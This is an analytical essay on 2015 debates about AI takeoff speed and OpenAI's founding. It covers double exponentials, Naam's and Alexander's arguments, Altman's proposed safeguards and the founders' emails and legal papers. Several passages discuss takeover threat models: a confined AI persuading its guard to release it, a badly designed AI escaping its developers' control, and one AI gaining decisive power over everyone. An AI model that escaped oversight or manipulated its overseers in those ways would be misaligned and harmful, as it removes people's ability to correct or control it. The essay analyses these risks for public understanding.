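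Altman then wrote that recursive self-improvement was so powerful that it was hard to have strong opinions on whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. This conflates the speed of takeoff with the time until human-level AI. Self-improvement can bring human-level AI sooner only if programs do a large share of AI research before they reach that level. Otherwise it affects only what happens afterwards. Altman's better reason for uncertainty about the date was that nobody understood how human intelligence works, so researchers "could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away."

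A sudden jump in AI capability could also happen without self-improvement if only a single algorithm is missing. Altman recalled an undergraduate adviser who was excited by brain research suggesting that there was only one algorithm to find. Altman also pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but do very different things. Yudkowsky had used similar evidence to argue against Hanson in 2008. The comparison suggests that a small change in design can have a large effect, but evolution took millions of years to make that change, and people took many thousands more to build the culture that makes them so much more capable than chimpanzees.

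### What "double exponential" means

Altman argued that progress in machine intelligence could rise vertically because it was "a double exponential function". He said that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would improve itself exponentially too.

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If programs get twice as good and computers get twice as fast every year, and the two gains multiply, the combined system gets four times better every year. Its growth is still exponential, but it doubles every six months instead of every twelve. A third exponential gain would raise the yearly factor further, and the growth would still be exponential.

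In a double exponential, the exponent grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^t). The yearly growth factor then rises each year, but the total never becomes infinite. Reaching infinity at a definite date requires even stronger feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year. The one after takes six months, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

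| Year | One exponential (2^t) | Two multiplied (4^t) | True double exponential (2^(2^t)) | Solomonoff's example (4 ÷ (4 − t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | infinite |

The last column is the lowest from the first year to the third. Of the four curves, it best fits Altman's description of progress that looks slow and then goes vertical. An exponential has no particular moment at which it turns upwards. The bend that always appears on ordinary axes moves when the scale of the graph changes.

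Economists usually write such feedback as a single equation:

growth per year = k × level^r

Here k is a constant and r measures how strongly the current level feeds back into growth. Bostrom's cases fit the same equation once the AI supplies the effort. Constant recalcitrance gives r = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth. Recalcitrance that halves with each doubling of intelligence gives r = 2, as in Solomonoff's example. If r is even slightly above 1, the level reaches infinity at a finite date.

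Altman's prediction that software would improve itself "at an exponential rate" fits r = 1, the weakest feedback that still produces exponential growth. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom*, a post arguing that AI may not improve explosively, expresses his proposal as the same equation.

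Altman can be read more generously. If self-improving software made the growth rate itself grow exponentially, the outcome would be a true double exponential. In the equation, this happens when growth is proportional to the level times its own logarithm, a narrow band between r = 1 and anything higher. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers did all the work and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. But small changes in the assumptions give very different answers. A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, considers growth proportional to the logarithm alone. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than in a straight line. The post compares designing machines to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

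Ord also argues that the usual equation makes infinity look too easy to reach because it treats improvement as continuous. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, even a month, only finitely many generations fit before any date, so the level stays finite however much each generation gains. Growth may still be far faster than exponential, but it can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely because training runs and chip factories can't get arbitrarily quick.

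The shape of the curve doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be. Ordinary exponential growth that doubled every week would leave a parliament no time to debate a response. The growth in Solomonoff's example would take four centuries to reach infinity if the first doubling took two hundred years instead of two. Altman gave no figures for how long the doublings would take, which he needed to show that things could get out of control very quickly. Grace had made much the same criticism of Bostrom's chapter a few months earlier. Ten years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) said that research was still inconclusive on whether software progress can feed back on itself strongly enough to cause explosive growth. It cited a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of such growth within two years of human-level AI at 20 per cent.

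### Naam's objection

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam had argued against a hard takeoff in early 2014, a year before Altman's posts. In the updated version of his essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as clever as the team that built it could then make a successor 40 per cent cleverer than itself. That successor could manage a gain of only 19 per cent, and the gains would keep shrinking until the machine had roughly doubled its intelligence. Naam took the square from chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods for modelling molecules need about four times the computation for twice as many particles.

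Naam's figures come from taking square roots. The square root of 2 is about 1.41, and the square root of 1.41 is about 1.19. In the original version, which the essayist Gwern quotes, the same square root led instead to the conclusion that the AI could design a machine only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The conclusions differ because the original version used 1.41 as a multiple of the human team's intelligence rather than the AI's own.

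The ceiling also depends on each machine making one attempt and then stopping. Suppose instead that work accumulates, and that reaching level N takes N² units of effort in total. The next level then takes effort in proportion to N, and a machine at level N supplies effort in proportion to N, so intelligence rises at a constant rate, with no ceiling and no takeoff. Naam's conclusion therefore still holds if difficulty really does grow this way, but he supported that assumption with only an analogy and no measurements.

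Naam's more concrete evidence was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then helped to design the next ones. This loop helped to drive decades of exponential progress, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Naam added that the first AI cleverer than any one person would still be far less capable than all the people and machines in the organisations that had produced it, and that one of those organisations would probably offer it a job.

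Altman could have answered that Intel's engineers didn't get faster when its chips did. In Solomonoff's example the researchers are software, so faster chips make them faster. A company that has built one artificial engineer can also run as many copies as its computers will hold. This is a good answer to the job-offer joke but a weaker one to the constant doubling time, because chip-making has needed more and more researchers just to maintain its pace, and a growing supply of artificial ones might only maintain that pace.

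Naam's argument about incentives was weaker. He wrote that very few people were working on strong AI, because companies gained nothing from a car or a search engine with feelings and opinions. But he published the original essay at about the time Google bought DeepMind, and the danger Altman described doesn't require feelings, only a capable program with a badly chosen goal. The novelist William Hertling replied to Naam within weeks in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014). He compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

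Altman was less patient with doubters. *Technology predictions* listed famous mistakes, such as Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933, and ended with "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", credited to many otherwise smart people in 2015. The list shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but because Altman chose the examples for being wrong, it doesn't show how often such doubts turn out to be right. It also includes an overly optimistic prediction, again credited to many otherwise smart people, that Bitcoin would pass $10,000 by the end of 2014.

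### The brain in a footnote

In a footnote to part 2, Altman suggested a way to guess the date. Assume that a human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that the average cell fires five times a second. Then work out when a computer will have enough memory and speed to simulate that. He left the sum to the reader:

100 trillion synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10^14 events a second

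Nvidia's Titan X, one of the fastest graphics cards of 2015, could do about 6 × 10^12 calculations a second. If each event took one calculation, about eighty cards would match the brain, at a cost of roughly $80,000. Using Legg's estimate of 10^16 operations a second, it would take about 1,700 cards. A large company could already have afforded either number.

Memory was a harder limit. Storing just one byte per synapse takes 100 terabytes, and the card held 12 gigabytes, so the brain's connections would have filled more than 8,000 cards. The cards would have had to exchange signals constantly, which is far slower than calculating on a single chip.

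One calculation per event is also a very generous assumption. Naam described an IBM simulation with almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's brain, which ran on 147,456 processors and took 600 seconds to simulate one second. Simulating 100 trillion synapses in real time with the same method would require a machine nearly 7,000 times as powerful. Even that simulation left out the receptors on which neurotransmitters and drugs act, the glial cells that surround neurons and seem to matter for thought, and the effects of the brain's electric fields. Some of these details may not matter for intelligence, but nobody knew which.

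The comparison also leaves out learning. It estimates what it takes to run a brain that already works, but a newborn's brain needs years of experience before it can do much. Researchers would also have to find the learning method and carry out the training. Altman acknowledged that the algorithms were a separate question. He thought neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, but he thought unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns without labels or rewards, was weaker and probably critical.

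Altman used the footnote only for the timeline, but combined with his suggestion that one algorithm might be missing, it makes a better argument for a fast takeoff than the double exponential does. If computers are already powerful enough and only the algorithm is missing, whoever finds it can run the result on thousands of machines at once, without waiting for new hardware. Altman didn't make this argument, which depends on there being a single missing algorithm. His main evidence for that was the opinion of some respected brain researchers.

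### Five rules for the first superhuman machine

In part 2, Altman called on all governments, starting with the United States, to regulate SMI, and he made five proposals. He wanted rules that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because he thought what happened with the first SMI would probably be very important.

Altman proposed that governments first monitor progress by looking for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how. These demonstrations would be useful only if capability grew slowly relative to the time between them. If inspectors came every six months and a takeoff lasted three months, they might find a harmless system on one visit and a superintelligence on the next.

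The second proposal was for safeguards during development. Beyond a certain point, companies might have to work on computers disconnected from any network, submit some of their code to outside reviewers, and have a person intervene before self-improving software moved on to each new version. The last rule bears most directly on takeoff speed because it sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument rules out a vertical rise.

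Setting a minimum time for each round of improvement wouldn't necessarily rule out a fast takeoff. If the law set a minimum of one month in Solomonoff's example, the first five doublings would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, unaffected by the rule. After that the system would double every month, becoming about 4,000 times more capable within a year. A useful rule would need much longer pauses or a limit on how much each version could gain. It would also have to define a version, since a neural network in training adjusts itself many thousands of times. And the person giving approval would have to be able to tell whether the new version was safe, which is the control problem.

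Altman expected such safeguards to help only with accidental errors, since people would always be the weak link. He referred to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI persuades its human guard to let it out.

The third proposal would give the first SMI three built-in rules. It must do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it must detect other SMIs under development but take no action against them, and it must otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build any of this. The second rule is puzzling even if it could be built. If the first SMI matters most because it can quickly surpass everything else, only it could stop a dangerous second one, yet the rule forbids it to try. People would have to act on its warning, which they could do only if the second system took off slowly enough. Altman didn't explain the rule, but it would prevent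 the first SMI's owner from using the system to suppress every competitor, so he may have considered unilateral control the greater danger.

Altman's remaining proposals were to fund groups that complied, especially those working on safety, and to plan for a happy long-term future with SMI. He thought the most optimistic version of that future was some kind of merger between people and machines.

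Altman expected the rules to work mainly through funding, since large companies and venture investors don't want to break major laws. He thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed than a lone inventor in a garage, and that US companies were far enough ahead that a little regulation wouldn't make them lose the race. As a precedent for government control, he mentioned SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that private researchers developed and the US government classified. Hanson's argument favoured openness, the opposite of keeping research secret by law.

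Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts and singled out one of them, "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". The others included Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charitable foundation with a growing interest in AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute. So before he had a laboratory to promote, Altman was talking to people who had thought hard about these questions. The acknowledgments don't show that any of them agreed with him about a vertical rise, or who suggested what.

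### "The Merge"

Altman returned to the subject in *The Merge* in December 2017, two years after OpenAI began. He wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when people and machines would merge, or machines would surpass people, fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment, and the merge now looked like "a gradual process" that had begun a few years earlier. As evidence, he wrote that phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He also borrowed Musk's image, writing that humanity could either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully.

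Altman's later description of a gradual process need not mean he had changed his mind about speed, although in 2015 he had mentioned a gradual course only briefly, in brackets. The gradual process is the merging of people with their technology, which could go slowly for decades before a machine reached human level and then improved very quickly. A few paragraphs later Altman warned that "Double exponential functions get away from you fast." This time the two exponentials were better hardware and the growing number of smart people working on AI. Multiplying them gives only an ordinary exponential. They would give a true double exponential only if each extra researcher raised the growth rate of progress, and the history of chip-making suggests otherwise, since its doubling time stayed constant while its workforce grew. Altman had a new reason to expect progress soon, because AI breakthroughs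 at OpenAI had closely followed increases in computing power, but he had no new argument about what would happen after a machine reached human level.

Hudson (2017) replied the same day in *We're not in the merge*, objecting that using a tool, or even deferring to it, is not merging with it. By that standard, crows, which also use tools, would have started merging long ago. New tools help people design newer ones, but a person was still directly involved. He suggested watching for progress without one, such as software that found ways to get much more performance out of existing hardware, and remarked that AI hadn't yet contributed much to writing software. This was a better test of whether a takeoff had begun than how addictive people found their phones. By 2026 Ord could list minor examples of AI designing faster methods of multiplication and helping to write the code for new AI systems,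 though people still directed much of the work.

Altman eventually stopped describing progress as a vertical line. In 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

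## The 2015 plan for OpenAI: spreading AI widely so that nobody wins alone

On the evening of 25 May 2015, less than three months after publishing his ideas for regulating superhuman AI, Altman emailed Musk about building it. He said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator might start "a Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top fifty researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the researchers would earn roughly what a successful start-up would have paid them. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

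Altman's conclusion depends on two assumptions beyond his premise. Even if nobody can stop AI, who builds it first matters only if the first builder gets a lead that others can't soon close. The good a new competitor does must also outweigh the harm of making everyone else hurry. A fast takeoff makes being first more valuable, but it also increases the temptation to skip safety work. Altman didn't mention speed in the email, so it's unclear whether he expected a fast takeoff.

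The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), which the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley signed with more than thirty academics, campaigners and others, quotes the email as evidence that the founders didn't want a company with shareholders to build AGI. That goes a little beyond the text, because Altman named only Google and didn't say whether he objected to its shareholders, its managers or its lead in AI.

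By 24 June 2015, Sam Altman had proposed to Elon Musk a laboratory that would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

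So Altman wanted to distribute the use of AI but not the decisions about it. If the plan had worked, one foundation would for a time have had the only general AI in the world, and five men from the technology business would have settled every hard question about it. That period could have lasted a few weeks or many years, depending on how quickly they shared the AI. Altman didn't discuss this stage or yet explain why a distributed future was the safest one.

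The same email shows that he never intended to publish everything. He wanted "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". He also proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was running. In his blog posts he had asked governments to act first.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

In 2023 Musk gave the broadcaster Tucker Carlson another account of how OpenAI began. He said it existed because of his late-night conversations with Larry Page, the Google chief executive who had reportedly led the purchase of DeepMind. The two were close friends, and Musk thought Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough.

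The New York Times later described one such conversation, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page told him people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk said afterwards that the insult was "the last straw". Walter Isaacson's biography dates the same quarrel to 2013.

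If the party was in July 2015, Musk had already said "Agree on all" to a plan for getting ahead of Google, so the quarrel can't have started the project, though it may have made him more generous later in the year. If the party was in 2013, the quarrel came before Google bought DeepMind and would help explain why the sale alarmed him. The two old friends may also have had the same argument more than once.

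In these accounts, Page and Musk disagreed about whether it would matter if machines replaced people, not about how soon or how suddenly that might happen. Page's future also contained many AIs, and Musk thought it would be fatal. Musk therefore needed the AIs to be both numerous and on the side of their users.

### The second key

In October, Altman suggested in an email that the laboratory have a Safety Board as the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits. The phrase presumably comes from missile launches that need two officers with separate keys. Altman and Musk would be the first two members, and three others might join over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "what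 turns out to be the wrong direction".

Altman's next version, on 20 November, gave this job to the ordinary board of directors. The board would consist of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who planned to elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk objected that the laboratory looked like a subsidiary of Y Combinator and that stock in Y Combinator would confuse people's incentives, but he didn't comment on the rule.

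DeepMind's founders had reportedly asked for a stronger safeguard when they sold to Google. According to Hodson's sources, their agreement gave the Ethics Board control of AGI itself, while Altman's clause covered only release. A system that improved itself very quickly would probably do so on the laboratory's own computers before anyone had asked to publish it, so the clause would not have applied. The clause could have stopped OpenAI from publishing a method that somebody careless would use to build a dangerous system first, but only if the directors spotted the danger while the method was still a piece of research. In a slow takeoff, they could have watched what people did with each release and become stricter, but in a fast one they might not have had a chance to correct a mistake.

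### From Freemind to OpenAI

Musk proposed the name "Freemind". He explained in another November email that it conveyed digital intelligence that anyone could use freely, whereas DeepMind was taking a "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. He wanted an independent charity devoted to "strong AI distributed widely to humanity", and he said he would take time away from SpaceX and Tesla if necessary, since AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". The email expresses worry about the timeline ("near-term") and about unilateral control (the ring), but it at most hints at a fast takeoff.

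Altman's alternatives were "Axon" or something to do with Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that sounded "too much like we are replacing humans".

The founders also promised openness because they needed to hire people. On 22 November, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and said that appealing to researchers mattered most. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about "humanity winning" instead of any one company winning. Musk wanted public support too. He thought the planned figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI eventually raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, according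 to *Not for Private Gain*.

On 8 December, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He wrote that the company's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated". Altman kept the first phrase and changed the second, writing that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The opening published three days later was less specific. In it, OpenAI said that it aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and that freedom from financial obligations would help it "better focus on a positive human impact". Later in the announcement, OpenAI still called for AI to be spread as broadly and evenly as possible.

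In public, the founders left out the exceptions they had discussed in private. The Verge's launch-day report, *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world* (2015), described a venture devoted to "open-source research". Lashinsky (2015) reported in Fortune a promise of research that could be widely shared. Neither the reporters nor their readers could have known about the second key or the draft bylaw. Anyone who joined or gave money because of the announcement would reasonably have expected OpenAI to publish nearly everything.

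On the day it launched, OpenAI was already competing to keep its staff. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and he asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". If the aim was to stop one company from getting too far ahead, the shortage of people was a problem, because a small laboratory can let everyone use its code by publishing it but still needs researchers to produce new ideas.

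### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Altman and Musk gave their reasons that December in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, the main passages of which are quoted in the electronics magazine Elektor. Altman used the example of Dr Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. He argued that people are safe from someone like him because most people are good and their "collective force" can contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, and he found this far more likely than "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else".

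Musk wanted AI to be an extension of each person instead of "a large central intelligence that's kind of an other". He gave email, social media and phone apps as examples, saying that they make people "effectively" superhuman and that nobody thinks of them as something separate.

The argument assumes that the AIs are of roughly similar power. A thousand ordinary people can overpower one strong man, but a thousand chess beginners can't beat a grandmaster by voting on each move. Whether the AIs stay close in power depends on how far ahead the leader starts and how fast everyone is improving. If every system doubles in capability at the same steady rate, then:

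leader's advantage = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that one group starts ten weeks before the rest. If capability doubles every year, the group is 14 per cent ahead, and its rivals can easily resist it together. If capability doubles every week, it is 1,024 times ahead. Altman's factor of a billion is about thirty doublings, so a lead that large would require a head start of thirty years at the yearly rate but only thirty weeks at the weekly rate.

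Other people also need enough time to notice a dangerous system, agree on what it is doing and respond. Lashinsky wrote that intelligent machines didn't frighten him, because history suggests that people eventually learn to harness technology. This is sensible if the takeoff is slow, but that learning has usually taken years of accidents and new laws. A fast takeoff, by definition, doesn't allow that time. It will usually also destroy the balance of power, unless many groups start at almost the same time. Openness could help them do so, because publishing a method immediately reduces everyone else's disadvantage. This is the strongest argument for the founders' plan. But if capability doubles every week, a three-week delay leaves the leader with eight times the capability of the others.

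The plan also requires good people to be able to control their own AIs. Most humans may well be good, but that isn't evidence that their AIs will be good if the makers can't control them. If everybody uses the same published program and it has a hidden flaw, a million copies may all fail in the same way and be unable to check one another. Musk's idea of AI as an extension of its user would solve this problem if anyone could build such an AI. His examples, such as email, don't show that anyone could, because an email program has no plans of its own. He claimed only that the group wanted to guide AI in that direction "to the degree that we can". Earlier that year Altman had admitted that nobody knew how to build basic rules of conduct into a superhuman machine.

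Even with all of this in place, defence would have to be about as easy as attack for the plan to work. In February Altman had compared AI with an engineered virus. If one biologist released such a virus, the others couldn't prevent deaths, even though nearly all of them are decent people with similar laboratories, because a virus spreads in days and a vaccine takes months. Defenders may fare better with AI in some areas, such as finding and repairing software faults, but the founders didn't explain why they expected this to be true in general.

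Altman's wording makes it hard to tell how much he was relying on openness. In the Levy interview he seemed to be forecasting that no single AI would get a billion times ahead. If that is very unlikely anyway, there is little need for a new laboratory to prevent it. But The Verge's launch report described his plan as hedging humanity's bets against a single centralised AI, which implies that he took the possibility seriously. The two accounts are consistent if he thought that a single winner was unlikely but worth guarding against, and that shared research would make it less likely still. Hanson had made much the same case in 2008. The argument works well against a company that gets ahead slowly by keeping secrets but, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued within a week of the launch, it works badly in a fast takeoff.

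Altman's explanation for the nonprofit structure didn't depend on how fast AI would improve. Asked in Vanity Fair that month why OpenAI wouldn't try to make money, he said that the "misaligned incentives there would be suboptimal to the world as a whole".

### The legal papers

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December, the same day that Musk and Altman were working on the opening paragraphs. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's registry of charities. In the certificate, OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

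The phrase "seek to" commits OpenAI only to trying to open-source its technology, and the certificate doesn't explain when doing so is "applicable" or who decides. The founders could have withheld a dangerous system without breaking this promise, and perhaps a valuable one too, if they could argue that publishing it wouldn't benefit the public. The certificate doesn't mention AGI or safety.

Press coverage of the trial may quote a different text from this one. The Verge dates Exhibit 16 to 8 December 2015 and calls it the official articles of incorporation, but the certificate that OpenAI filed that day doesn't contain the wording The Verge quotes.

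| | Certificate filed in December 2015 | Exhibit 16, as The Verge quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Sharing | "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |

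The exhibit is probably a later version. *Not for Private Gain* traces the line about AGI to amended articles that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020. Delaware law requires a restated certificate to give the date of the original filing, which could easily explain the mistake.

OpenAI has also presented the newer wording as dating from its founding. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) attributed it to the founders. In a court filing a month earlier, the company said it had pursued "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. This has some basis, because the launch announcement talked about benefiting humanity as a whole. But the change removed a qualified promise to publish technology and left a promise to share benefits, which a company can keep without publishing anything.

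A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that dropping the commitment to open source was illegal, because donors had given money under the original terms. The petitioners acknowledged reasons to worry about open-source AI, but they thought OpenAI had made the change for its investors. Altman and Musk had discussed limits on openness in 2015, when OpenAI had no investors, so profit can't be the only explanation for such limits, though this doesn't settle what motivated the later amendment.

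The rule about dangerous releases didn't get into OpenAI's bylaws. The version that took effect on 4 January 2016 has no clause requiring the board's consent before a release. The board had general authority over everything OpenAI did, so it could still have forbidden a release or passed a resolution requiring staff to ask first. The clause would not have bound the directors tightly anyway, since they were also the corporation's only members, and the members could change the bylaws.

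The board was also smaller than Altman had planned. The *Initial Registration Form* of August 2017 lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was president. It does not list Sutskever. Two directors made a quorum, so any two who agreed could decide what OpenAI released.

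## The January 2016 emails on open-sourcing AI

On 17 December 2015, within a week of the founders' promise of openness, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He argued that OpenAI's plan could end in disaster if AI improved suddenly. Musk received the essay by email two weeks later. The short exchange that followed is the only one known from OpenAI's founding period in which anyone argues from a "hard takeoff" by name.

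Alexander was responding to what the founders had said in public. In the interview with Steven Levy, Altman had promised, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Alexander couldn't have known that Altman had privately proposed a "second key" for dangerous releases. Near the end of the essay, he wrote that he hoped OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

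### The careful developer and the careless one

Alexander opened with a parable set in 1920. Some rich and clever people worry that one country will corner the world's uranium, build the atomic bomb and rule everyone else. They invent a bomb that anyone can make without uranium, using parts from a Model T Ford, and send the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

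This makes the objection vivid but isn't evidence about AI, since the story takes for granted that small mistakes are fatal and that anyone can afford the parts. Alexander's real argument was about a race. Altman had worried about Dr Evil, who would use AI to do harm on purpose. Alexander thought that if anybody at all could control the first superintelligence, even Dr Evil, people would have been luckier than they had any right to expect. He replaced Dr Evil with two other characters. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and he tests his own for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr Amoral wins any race in which they start level. Dr Good's position comes down to one condition:

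Dr Good finishes first only if his lead is longer than his tests

If the tests take two years and Dr Good has a three-year lead, he can finish them and still be a year ahead. If he publishes his methods as he goes, his lead shrinks to the time Dr Amoral needs to download them and get them running, which is too short for the tests.

Publication also increases the number of people who can make the fatal mistake. If each group able to build the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being careless, the chance that all of them are careful is 73 per cent with three groups and about half a per cent with fifty. Altman's point that most people are good doesn't resolve this, because one careless group is enough to cause disaster unless the others can contain what it builds.

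Secrecy helps in this model only if the careful developer is ahead. OpenAI was six days old when Alexander wrote, and by Musk's own account, much larger organisations outgunned it. If one of them was the model's Dr Amoral, OpenAI could have lost the race even if it kept all its work secret.

### Alexander's case for a fast takeoff

Alexander defined a hard takeoff as a sudden jump in what AI can do relative to the progress of research. In his example, a toy AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. This takeoff begins earlier than Bostrom's, which starts at human level, so it also includes the last part of the progress toward AGI.

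He argued that such a jump had already happened once. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but people got from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands of years. He imagined a scale of intelligence based on how much work evolution had to do to reach each level. Nematode worms were at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so nearly everything that matters in practice happened in the last point or so.

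Alexander made up the numbers, so they can only illustrate the idea. The history also supports him less than it appears to. Human brains changed rather little between the spear and the nuclear bomb, but the stock of knowledge shared by a very large number of people grew. This is closer to Hanson's account of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

Alexander's better argument was that intelligence seems easy to increase once the basic design exists. If the cleverest people married one another for a few generations, their great-grandchildren would probably be very clever, without having any new parts in their brains. He suspected that human intelligence is limited mostly by trade-offs, such as how large a head can fit through the birth canal, or whether faster-growing neurons would cause more cancer. Computers have neither problem, so researchers might need only the few principles that produce cow-level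 intelligence. They could then reach human level by simulating 100 billion neurons, and go beyond it by simulating a trillion.

In Bostrom's terms, this is a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall at about the point where machines become interesting. But ten times as many neurons need at least ten times as much computing power, and the larger network also has to learn. If the researchers were already using the biggest computer in the world, they would have to wait for a bigger one. Alexander's mechanism gives a takeoff of weeks only if a lot of unused hardware is available when the principles are found, as in Legg's Halloween scenario.

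Alexander also observed that it took all of history until nineteenth-century Britain to invent a vehicle as fast as a running human, and only four more years to invent one twice as fast. This is a good warning against treating human level as a natural stopping place, but it is little help in predicting what comes next, because vehicle speeds did not keep doubling every four years. If they had done so for a century, starting from a runner's 20 kilometres an hour, vehicles would have reached more than half the speed of light.

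### Four combinations of speed and control

Alexander described openness as a tradeoff. He wrote that if takeoff is slow and there is no control problem, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI, but if takeoff is fast and the control problem is hard, it destroys everybody. He also briefly discussed one of the other two combinations.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
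|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness prevents a monopoly, though Alexander doubted that the monopoly would be very bad | Alexander said almost nothing about this case |
| **Fast takeoff** | Openness gives Dr Evil a weapon | Openness lets Dr Amoral finish first, and nobody controls the result |

The founders' plan makes the most sense if takeoff is slow and AI is easy to control. Even then, Alexander thought it would do little good. He argued that people had once been terrified that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, and then Apple and Google beat it. He also argued that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the poor would probably get AI too, and that the government could regulate or break up a company that became too powerful. But no regulator could stop a government with the only powerful AI from using it on its own citizens. Openness may therefore be worth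 more in this case than Alexander allowed, though people would also have years to resist a monopoly that took years to form.

Control might instead be easy and takeoff fast. The fear of one ruler is most reasonable in this case, since the first developer would quickly get an obedient machine that nobody could oppose. Alexander agreed that Dr Evil would then be a real danger, and concluded that nobody should give him the research. But the danger of a single ruler remains if the research is kept secret, because whoever was ahead would become that ruler. Alexander more or less accepted this. He asked whether Larry Page would be a worse ruler than some existing ones, and though he preferred constitutional government, he didn't think rule by Google was comparable to extinction.

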